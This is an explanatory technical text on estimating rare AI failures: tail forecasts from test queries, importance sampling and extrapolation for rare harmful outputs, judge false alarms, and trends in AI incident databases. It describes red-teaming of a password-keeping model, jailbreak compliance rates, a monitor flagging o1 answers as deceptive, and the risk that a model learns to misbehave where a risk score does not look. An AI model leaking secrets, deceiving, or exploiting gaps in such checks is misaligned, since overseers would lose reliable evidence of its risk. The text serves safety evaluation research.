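2. Fit the line to the test scores and measure its squared error for the highest deployment scores.
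3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error.

This makes the model more dangerous if done carelessly, because raising the test scores until they match the deployment scores also improves the forecast. In one such run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the probability of the worst failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a query's own score. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

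The main test was a game in which the model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used during training, the training cut a small Qwen3 model's squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank about eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the probability of leaks, and a statistical correction of the original forecasts each cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

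A second test used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform the task well. Adding a statistical correction to both raised the factor to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

Much of the improvement in the password game may come from squeezing the scores together rather than straightening the tail, since closely spaced scores leave less room for forecast error. In a later version of the game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After the researchers adjusted for the narrower spread, the factor was 0.20, meaning that the adjusted error rose fivefold and the tail had become harder to forecast relative to its spread. They treat this adjustment as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure. The developer still gets a safer model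 and a smaller forecast error, but the result does not show that the model's failures have become more regular.

A gentler version of the training allows lowered scores to rise back towards their original values and discourages squeezing. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of that gain remained after the adjustment for spread. On WildChat, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. Some individual prompts became riskier, with probabilities up to ten times as high as before.

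In an earlier attempt on WildChat, all twelve training runs improved the forecast, and the probability of the worst failure fell by an average of 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, depending on the size of the model. But the models had stopped working. In the cases the researchers checked, most replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had mistakenly applied to the token that begins the model's private reasoning, while p depended on the first token of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method, but the runs do show that even a useless model can have a low risk score and an accurate forecast.

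Training on a risk score could also teach a model to misbehave in parts of the reply that the score does not cover, for example by revealing the password later. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. This is reassuring for the password game, but the researchers trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and their risk scores for language models covered only one token of the reply.

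The training also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of queries, which the original method was meant to avoid. It makes most sense for a developer who expects to make many forecasts of the same kind and can spread the work over them. It can handle a difference between test and deployment if the developer has samples of both. When test sets contained only the mildest attacks and deployment sets contained the others, training on the same split worked almost as well as before, with a factor of 59 instead of 61. But the training data had already included the kinds of attack found in that deployment, so the experiment did not test whether the forecast would hold for an attack that nobody had thought to include.

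## Language models: measuring rare outputs by sampling them more often

To forecast the worst query, a tester first needs the elicitation probability p of each test query. The simplest way to measure p is to send the query n times and count the answers that show the unwanted behaviour. The count is nearly Poisson with mean np, so the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Bringing it down to 10% takes np = 100, or

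n = 100/p

If p is one in a million, the tester needs 100 million answers to a single query to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%, and a person or a program has to judge each answer. A 95% interval of ±10% would take nearly four times as many. With 10,000 answers, the count is zero 99% of the time, and the rule of three then gives only an upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

### Importance sampling

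Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution, in which the unwanted behaviour is common, and then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives the answer x, and Q(x) the probability that an altered version of the model gives the same answer. Let h(x) be 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The tester draws n answers from the altered version and calculates

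p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

If the altered version gives an unwanted answer a thousand times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a hit. The tester can compute the weights because a language model assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of these. The estimate is unbiased, since its average over all possible samples is

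Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x) = Σ P(x) h(x) = p

This only requires that the altered version can produce every unwanted answer that the original can. The variance is another matter:

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × [Σ h(x) P(x)²/Q(x) − p²]

The variance is zero if the altered version gives only unwanted answers, in the same proportions as the original does, because every weight then equals p. But if the altered version rarely gives an unwanted answer that the original gives relatively often, P²/Q is large for that answer, which makes the variance large.

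Suppose p is one in a million and the unwanted answer comes in two forms.

| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 1 in 10 million | 50% | 0.0000002 |
| Form B | 9 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.9 |
| Harmless | nearly 100% | nearly 50% | 2 |

A test of 1,000 answers usually contains about 500 of form A and none of form B. The estimate is then 1 in 10 million, which is ten times too low, with an apparent standard error of only 3%. Repeating the test gives almost the same result 999 times out of 1,000. In the remaining case, one answer of form B raises the estimate to about 9 in 10,000, which is 900 times too high. These results average one in a million, but no single test comes close to it. Reducing the true error to 10% would take 81 million samples, nearly as many as plain sampling needs. A common check is whether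 the weights of all the samples average 1. Here they do, because the harmless answers dominate the average, so the check does not reveal the problem.

Long answers also make the weight highly variable, because it is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. For an answer of T tokens, the variance of the weight is then about e^(0.04T) − 1 times its squared mean. This multiple is about 54 for 100 tokens and almost 500 million for 500 tokens.

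### Sampling against extrapolation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three small models, with one, two and four layers. The randomness came only from the inputs, which they drew from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. The model always output its top-ranked next token, and they estimated the probability that this would be one particular token.

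To establish ground truth, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. The ground truth is imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 50%.

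The two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that were more likely to produce the target token. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs. The extrapolation methods did not need to observe the event. The better one recorded the model's internal activations on n inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs to make n² artificial cases. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion cases, but the result is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

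Both importance sampling methods outperformed both extrapolation methods, and all four outperformed plain sampling, though the simpler extrapolation method only barely did. The budget was 1/65,536 of the one used for the ground truth, but it did not give the same accuracy.

Wu and Hilton's main score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is r − ln r − 1, which is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The results were much the same when they used the squared error of the logarithm, which penalizes both equally. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and many of the methods' estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with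 Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have these true probabilities, and propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They note that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens.

Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling must fail for a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. No search would find an input that gives a chosen hash, so the estimated probability of that hash would be zero. If we treat the hash as random, the probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling could fail in the same way for a model that misbehaves only in response to a well-hidden cue.

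### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers while keeping the query fixed. They changed the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, and used two methods to keep it close to the original. One blends the token probabilities of the two versions. The other switches back to the original after the first few tokens, so that later tokens don't change the importance weight and long answers cause less variance. They chose the settings using 10% of the queries.

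They tested five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the rates from these 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also did at least as well as plain sampling for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, in tests of two models on 20 prompts per trait.

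The comparison cannot check very small probabilities. The smallest non-zero rate that 10,000 answers can show is 1 in 10,000, and a single hit is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out queries with no hits. If a query's true rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that it drops out of the comparison, and otherwise its reference value is at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which would take 20 trillion answers to confirm to within 10%. If the altered version had missed a form of harmful answer, like form B above, their experiment would not have revealed it.

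### Extrapolating from one model to another

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of a model. They blend its next-token scores with the original model's in different proportions, rather than reweighting its answers, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Where the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend that line to estimate the original's compliance rate.

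They tested this on Qwen 3 4B with prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They kept only the prompts that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts, then tried to identify which of these it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. This test measures only how well the method ranks prompts, not how accurate its estimated rates are, because dividing every rate by 1,000 would leave the ranking unchanged. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the fully altered version without the refinements of Angell and colleagues.

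Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested rates directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code. In one task, the model had to compare two secret tokens in a way that takes constant time, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. To make failures common, they reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the token probabilities, by an adjustable amount α. They then judged one batch of 1,024 answers at a single value of α. This batch gives both the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm, since

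slope of ln(failure rate) = average of d ln P_α(x)/dα over the failing answers x

where P_α(x) is the probability of answer x at that α. The token probabilities already contain everything needed for the right-hand side, so a second batch is unnecessary. The researchers extend a straight line with this slope to the original model, and also compute an importance sampling estimate from the same batch.

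The extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of the 41 failure rates compared. The smallest of the 41 rates was a few in 100,000. For the secret-token task, a preliminary version with four batches came within a factor of about 2.5, using 1/87 as many samples as direct counting.

Their results also include a real case of the problem with forms A and B. For one programming task, the amplified model wrote none of the faulty programs found in the direct count, and the importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. For another task, one rare failure happened to appear in the batch, and the estimate was 11 times too high. The extrapolated estimates for these two tasks were 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct counts. Extrapolation was less accurate elsewhere, with one estimate eight times too low and another five times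 too high. Importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation when the amplified model wrote the right kinds of failure, but a tester can only find out whether it does so by making the expensive direct count.

### Methods from statistical physics

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do not need a second model. They choose a numerical score φ(x) for each answer and sample from

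Q_λ(x) ∝ P(x) e^(−λφ(x))

where the sign and size of λ determine which extreme scores become common. To draw from this distribution, they start with one answer, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. They accept the new version with probability min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))) and otherwise keep the old one. After many such steps, the answers follow Q_λ. They then combine samples from several values of λ and reweight them to recover the original distribution.

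They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and had it add 100 tokens to the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. One score measured how hard the text was to read, and the other was the log-probability of the continuation. For comparison, they drew about 4.2 million continuations directly, generating about as many tokens as the new method used. Direct sampling can therefore check the estimates only for probabilities down to about one in a million, and the check is rough near that limit.

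The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that 8 million generations were enough to reach continuations with properties that occur only once in a hundred trillion. Plain sampling would need about 12 million times as many generations to produce one such continuation. That comparison relies on an estimate that nobody has checked directly. When the researchers doubled the number of steps, some estimates in the tail changed by almost their full value, though the researchers think these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

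The method also finds examples of rare outputs. Many of the least readable continuations were nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model had given this nonsense a high probability. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could in principle apply it to a commercial model whose weights are secret. Its main limitation for safety testing is that the tester has to find a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to being harmful. A yes-or-no verdict on harm gives the random walk no direction until it happens to reach a harmful answer.

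### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which engineers have long used to study structural failures, also needs such a score. It defines nested events F₁, F₂, …, F_L, each requiring a higher score than the one before, with the failure itself as the last. Then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_L given F_{L−1})

The tester draws N samples, sets a threshold that the top 10% pass, and uses a random walk from these to generate N new samples above the threshold. The tester then repeats the process, each time setting a higher threshold that keeps 10% of the new samples. A probability of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten. If the samples are independent, each step adds a relative variance of 9/N, so a total error of 10% takes 5,400 samples per step, or 32,400 in all, instead of 100 million with direct sampling. In practice the samples are correlated, so the tester needs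 more. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100,000 samples instead of 10 million for a probability of one in 100,000.

A poor score can mislead a tester here, much as a poor altered model can in importance sampling. If some failures develop from inputs that score low at first, the early steps discard those inputs, and the later steps can still give a stable estimate that is too low.

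Parulekar and Liu applied a version of this method to Wu and Hilton's models to estimate probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They sampled from a distribution fitted to the models' internal activations instead of sampling text, which avoids searching for an input. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Any error in the fitted distribution carries over into Parulekar and Liu's estimate, and taking more samples does not remove it.

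Wang and colleagues learn the score from labelled examples. In tests on misclassified images of handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times lower than with traditional subset simulation. They also used the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens conversations for unsafe content, to estimate the chance of a successful jailbreak in a population where at least one user in 1,000 is an attacker. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%.

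### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

An automatic judge, often another language model, usually decides which answers count as unwanted. Suppose it catches 90% of unwanted answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the true rate is one in a million, 100 million answers contain about 100 unwanted ones. The judge flags about 90 of these and about 100,000 harmless answers, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged answers is actually unwanted, and the estimated rate is about 1,000 times the true rate.

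Subtracting the expected number of false alarms does not solve this. If the tester measures the false-alarm rate on 10,000 harmless answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03%, which is 300 times the rate of harmful answers being measured. To keep false alarms below a tenth of that rate, the judge can wrongly flag at most one in 10 million harmless answers. By the rule of three, the tester would need to run the judge on 30 million harmless answers without a false alarm to show this.

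False alarms can matter at higher rates too. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's test of its o1 model, in which a monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. If that monitor had wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest answers, more than half of its flags would have been false. Pernice and Aranguri counted a prompt as dangerous if a language model judged at least one of 100,000 answers to be compliant. If that judge had made an average of one false alarm per 100,000 answers, it would have classified 63% of the safe prompts as dangerous.

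Importance sampling does not remove these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model. It can also make their effect erratic. In the table above, a harmless answer has a weight of 2, so one false alarm among 1,000 samples adds 0.2% to the estimate, or 2,000 times the true rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 40% of tests would contain at least one. A practical remedy is to have people read the flagged answers with the largest weights.

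A program can determine exactly, without a fallible judge, whether a model named a given token, how a text scores on a readability formula, or whether code uses an insecure comparison. Most of the successful checks below 1 in 10,000 involve such behaviours. "Gives useful help with a crime" is much harder to define, and a judge may miss harmful answers that are subtle or well disguised.

### What a measured rate applies to

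Unlike the Gumbel-tail forecast of the worst query, these sampling methods give a rate only for the inputs the tester has specified. A paraphrase can have a very different rate. For the request that Angell and colleagues estimated at 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, one rewording gave 1.5 × 10⁻³. The two approaches work best together, with importance sampling used to measure p for each test query and the forecast used to extend the results to untested queries.

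The tester also has to define the behaviour before estimating its rate. Wu and Hilton point out that the definition can be broad, since another model can judge whether an answer contains any bug, but a broad definition gives the judge more chances to raise false alarms. A narrow definition leaves out other failures. We can't infer how often a model deletes a user's files from how rarely it writes an insecure comparison. Testers can't estimate the rate of a failure they haven't thought of, and they may first learn of it from a report by someone it has harmed.

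## AI incident databases: watching for change in incomplete reports

When an AI system causes a harm that nobody tested for, the first public sign is often a news story, and several databases collect these stories. Few of the recorded events are severe, so the databases provide little direct evidence about the size of a future catastrophe. They could still help if regular analysis showed early that some kind of harm was becoming more common or more serious. Public health agencies use this kind of analysis, called surveillance, to track infectious diseases.

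### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Volunteers submit news reports, and editors decide which ones describe an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. It also proposes filing repeated events as variants of one incident if they share a cause, involve the same system and do similar harm. A face recognition system that misidentifies a thousand people at a checkpoint could then be one incident with 999 variants. The number of incidents can therefore be much smaller than the number of harmful events or people harmed.

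The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically groups news stories. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the monitor defines incidents more broadly, and that databases built around single events miss harms that accumulate slowly, such as the loss of human skills. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the monitor with the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Removing duplicates and stories without actual harm left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026.

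According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It adds no incidents of its own. Zhang, Ye and colleagues built the largest collection, RiskNet, by filtering hundreds of millions of news records in several languages (*RiskNet*, 2026).

| Collection | Who or what selects the incidents | Size |
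|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors | 1,200 incidents in October 2025, about 1,600 in 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software | 6,129 incidents after screening and removal of duplicates |
| RiskNet | Software | 54,386 incidents from 264,776 reports |

Even the largest of these numbers depends on how the software groups stories about the same event. In a test with 351 known incidents, RiskNet's software produced 476 groups. If it splits incidents at the same rate throughout, the true number of incidents in its reports is closer to 40,000.

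### Three reasons for a rising count

The expected number of reported incidents is a product:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × chance that an incident gets reported

The number of reports can rise because use grows, because incidents per unit of use increase, or because each incident is more likely to be reported, but only an increase in incidents per unit of use means that the systems have become more dangerous. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Assuming the chance of a report stayed the same, incidents per unit of use fell by 25% a year if use doubled each year, but rose by 25% a year if use grew by 20%. Good data on use would show whether the rate rose or fell only if the chance of a report did not change, because the number of reports and the amount of use determine only the product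 of the incident rate and the chance of a report.

The chance that an incident is reported depends on journalists, because companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the financial filings of the American-listed companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. Publicity can also lead to more publicity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported a "study" that had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Stories like this could lead people to look for more incidents of the same kind.

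### Correcting for delay and use

Counts for recent months are too low because some incidents have not yet reached the database. Let F(d) be the share of incidents that arrive within d months. Dividing the current count for a month d months ago by F(d) gives an estimate of that month's final count, which epidemiologists call a nowcast. This correction magnifies random variation. If F(1) is 20% and the database lists three incidents from last month, the estimate is 15, with a standard error of about 9. The method also assumes that reporting delays stay the same, but for deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found delays of several years for many incidents before 2019 and a median delay of one day since 2021.

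To correct for growing use, an analyst can put it into a negative binomial regression as an offset:

ln(expected count in month t) = a + bt + ln(use in month t)

The last term has a fixed coefficient of 1, so doubling the amount of use doubles the expected count. The estimate of b then measures how fast incidents per unit of use are growing, by a factor of e^b each month. Abraham and colleagues also add a term for Google searches, to allow for changes in public attention. But if searches rise because there are more incidents, this term removes part of the change the analyst is looking for.

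### When to raise an alarm

Control charts, first used in factories, flag any count more than a few standard deviations above the usual one. Suppose a database normally receives two reports a month of one kind of incident. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is 1.41, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 6.2, and seven or more reports in a month trigger an alarm. This happens by chance in 0.5% of months, or about once in 18 years.

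If the counts are overdispersed, the same limit is far too low. Abraham and colleagues used a dispersion parameter equivalent to k = 0.67 for deepfake incidents. With that value and a mean of 2, 7% of months have seven or more incidents, which means a false alarm every 14 months on average. Their data fitted k = 2 better, which still gives 3.5%. Recalculating the standard deviation with k = 0.67 gives 2.83 and raises the alarm threshold to 11 incidents, but 2% of months still reach it because the negative binomial is so skewed.

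Raising the limit to 16 brings the monthly false-alarm rate back to 0.5%, but it makes the chart slower to detect a real increase. If the true rate doubles to four a month, a Poisson count reaches its limit of 7 in 11% of months, so the alarm takes nine months on average. With clustered counts (k = 0.67), the count reaches 16 in only 4% of months, and the alarm takes almost two years on average.

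Cumulative sums can shorten the wait by remembering earlier months. The analyst starts at zero and updates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − r)

where xₜ is this month's count and r lies between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. An alarm follows when C reaches a limit h. Several slightly high months can then set off an alarm that none of them would have caused alone. With r = 3, h = 5 and Poisson counts, this method detects a doubling from two to four in about five months instead of nine. It gives a false alarm about every 16 years. At k = 0.67, however, the false alarms come every 16 months, so the method needs a realistic k as much as the control chart does.

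Changepoint detection looks back over the whole record for dates when the average level shifted. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT (pruned exact linear time), which divides the months into segments so as to minimize

sum of squared distances from each segment's mean + ρ × number of breaks

Adding a break between n₁ months and n₂ months whose means differ by Δ reduces the first term by n₁n₂Δ²/(n₁ + n₂). The algorithm keeps the break if this reduction exceeds the penalty ρ, so a small ρ produces many breaks. They used ρ = 2.43 for driverless cars. In pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, any given date has a 12% chance of passing that test, and a six-year record has more than 70 possible dates. They also chose ρ partly because the resulting breaks matched known events, so the match is not independent evidence that the breaks are real.

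### Driverless cars: news reports against mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues wanted to classify each type of AI incident by phase, as governments did with COVID-19. Their six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, unmitigated endemic, mitigated endemic, and a last phase in which controls keep incidents rare. In the endemic phases, incidents continue at a steady level. Each phase would require a different response from regulators, from simple monitoring to audits.

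Driverless cars allow a test of this approach because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025. From January 2019 onward, the correlation between monthly counts from the two sources was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

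They then assigned a phase to every month in each series, using the level and recent trend of the count. The two series agreed in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. Part of this disagreement was unavoidable, because more than half of the months in the news-based series were labelled as having no incidents, and the collision record never received that label. In the remaining 39 months, the labels agreed about 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance.

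A low correlation does not prove that news reports are biased either. Suppose collisions average ten a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists report a random 7% of them. The reported collisions would be a fair sample, but there would be so few each month that the correlation would be only about 0.4. The two records also cover different things. The 75 incidents include some from outside California, a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, and allegations about how Tesla described its driver assistance.

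Cruise, a driverless taxi company, provides better evidence of bias. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in the mandatory record fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. In the news-based series, the average risk score for the next six months rose because the accident and the suspension attracted so much coverage. An analyst with only the news reports could have concluded that the danger was growing after the company had stopped operating its cars.

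The phase rules are also too sensitive for a series this sparse. They label a month as rapid expansion if the standardized count rises by more than 0.05 a month over three months, but one more incident in the third month than in the first gives a slope of almost 0.6. The most recent month, February 2025, received this label with four incidents after the correction for delay, but a single incident after months with none would have received the same label.

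Dividing incidents by mileage gave a rate of 1.67 per million miles for December 2020 to November 2024, with a downward trend. Abraham and colleagues therefore attribute the number of incidents to growing use rather than declining safety. That may be true, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the rate includes some incidents from outside California but only miles driven within it.

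### Deepfakes: a break in March 2022

No mandatory record exists for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They approximated the amount of use by counting the "stars" that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They fitted a negative binomial regression that used this weighted count as the offset and included Google searches, then looked for breaks in the difference between the actual and expected incident counts.

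PELT detected a break in March 2022, and the signal stayed above its earlier level for all 43 remaining months. Abraham and colleagues concluded that deepfake incidents had moved permanently from a dormant phase to an endemic one. They repeated the analysis with other half-lives, dispersion parameters, penalties and thresholds, and each time found a low period followed by a high one.

This is good evidence that reported deepfake incidents became much more common, but the raw counts already show that, rising from 0.2–0.3 a month before the break to 6.5 a month after it. The date of the break is less certain. With other settings, the main break moved to September 2021 or February 2022. With five segments allowed, the high-risk phase began only in January 2023, when the raw counts also rose sharply. There were only about 15 incidents before March 2022, so a few more or fewer could easily move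 the break. Abraham and colleagues link March 2022 to the release of two popular tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have appeared only in 2023.

The regression's expected count already includes a curve that accelerates over time. The signal measures only departures from that curve, so a harm that grew exactly along it would show no excess risk. In the five-segment version, the last eight months had 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the record, yet the six-phase rules labelled them "rare and mitigated", partly because the number of GitHub stars had also grown. Stars do not measure how often people use a tool, and many people make deepfakes with commercial services instead, so nobody knows whether deepfakes had become safer per use.

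Claims about the effects of policy rest on even fewer incidents. Abraham and colleagues report that a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after. At the rates of that time, those six months would contain one or two incidents.

Their forecasts also show how little the record helps in predicting future incidents. Three standard methods predicted averages of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

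### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical procedure of this kind can determine the phase by itself, but that experts who know the technology can use one to help them determine it. Their driverless car results support the first part of this conclusion.

To support the positive half of its claim, the paper identifies three turning points from a reading of the incident reports: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. It says the two Cruise events match important breaks in the mandatory collision record. The nearest earlier breaks were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before the events. But 56 of the 74 months from January 2019 to February 2025 are within six months of a break, so a month chosen at random would match that closely about three times out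 of four.

No panel of experts took part, and the people making the judgment already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies do not make their cars more dangerous, so risk changes mainly with the number of miles driven. Surveillance is largely meant to check that assumption. They acknowledge that they identified changes in where and how much companies operated, rather than changes in risk per mile.

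Expert judgment may still be better than the rules. A simple, fair test would be to show the news reports one month at a time to experts who had not seen the mandatory collision record, and have them declare a phase before seeing the next month's reports. Comparing their declarations with that record would show whether the experts matched it more often than the rules did, and how long they took to notice a change.

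### How severe are the incidents?

Monitoring incident counts can detect that incidents are becoming more frequent, but the tail of the distribution depends on how large they are. Incident databases record size mostly as a rating. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each of ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This scale is ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Estimating a tail exponent requires sizes in deaths, dollars or some other unit, which ratings don't provide. The top rating also has no upper limit, so it hides differences in size among catastrophes, which are the differences that matter most.

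There are few severe cases in any event. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents from June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5. Even if we knew the dollar loss in each of those ten, an estimated tail exponent of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.3.

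Rating errors could outnumber the real cases, because only ten incidents received the top rating. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that language models occasionally invent details and tend to cluster their ratings in part of the scale. If the model wrongly gave the top rating to 1% of incidents, it would add 15 false cases to those ten. The AI Incident Database found wide disagreement between human and automatic severity ratings for some incidents, partly because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Human coders also have to guess. When a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues coded the worst case, as they did for a chatbot that persuaded a user to have a dog put down.

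A few poor severity ratings can greatly change the total for the driverless car data. Abraham and colleagues weighted incidents by severity, from 1 for negligible to 3 for minor, 10 for substantial and 50 for severe. They took the ratings from a field about national security, in which 33 incidents were negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. But at least two people died in the 75 incidents, one in a Tesla in 2016 and one in a collision with an Uber test car in 2018. If both deaths were rated minor, changing the ratings to severe would raise the weighted total for the decade from 180 to 274. The slight upward trend in severity that Abraham and colleagues report (p = 0.08) is therefore weak evidence that incidents became more severe.

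Giudici and colleagues tried to measure how concentrated AI harms are without treating ratings as quantities. For each type of harm, they counted how many incidents had each rating from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They used these counts to calculate a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. Environmental harm scored highest, at 0.461, followed by harm to infrastructure. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring categories may deserve closer examination.

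However, the index is high whenever most incidents have the same rating, whichever rating that is, so it does not measure severity. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462, almost exactly the value for environmental harm. That shared rating is "negligible", since MIT reports that only one incident in the tracker has a higher score for direct environmental damage. Malicious content had the lowest index but the highest direct ratings on a separate measure of severity. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not mean greater severity, which makes it hard to see why the index should guide priorities.

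RiskNet records how many reports describe each incident, but as Zhang and colleagues recognise, this count measures attention rather than the incident's size. A celebrity deepfake can produce hundreds of stories, while a faulty benefits algorithm that harms thousands of people may produce one. About 30% of RiskNet's incidents have a single report, the average is 4.9, and the tail roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether this exponent describes the density, which would make β = 1.53, or the survival function.

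Even as a measure of attention, the exponent depends on how the software groups reports. For each report, RiskNet's software checks only the 150 most similar reports on each of two measures, and it groups reports only if it classifies every pair as describing the same event. The largest incident has 151 reports, which suggests that this limit cuts off the tail. A looser rule, which joined any chain of matching reports, put more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection, into one incident.

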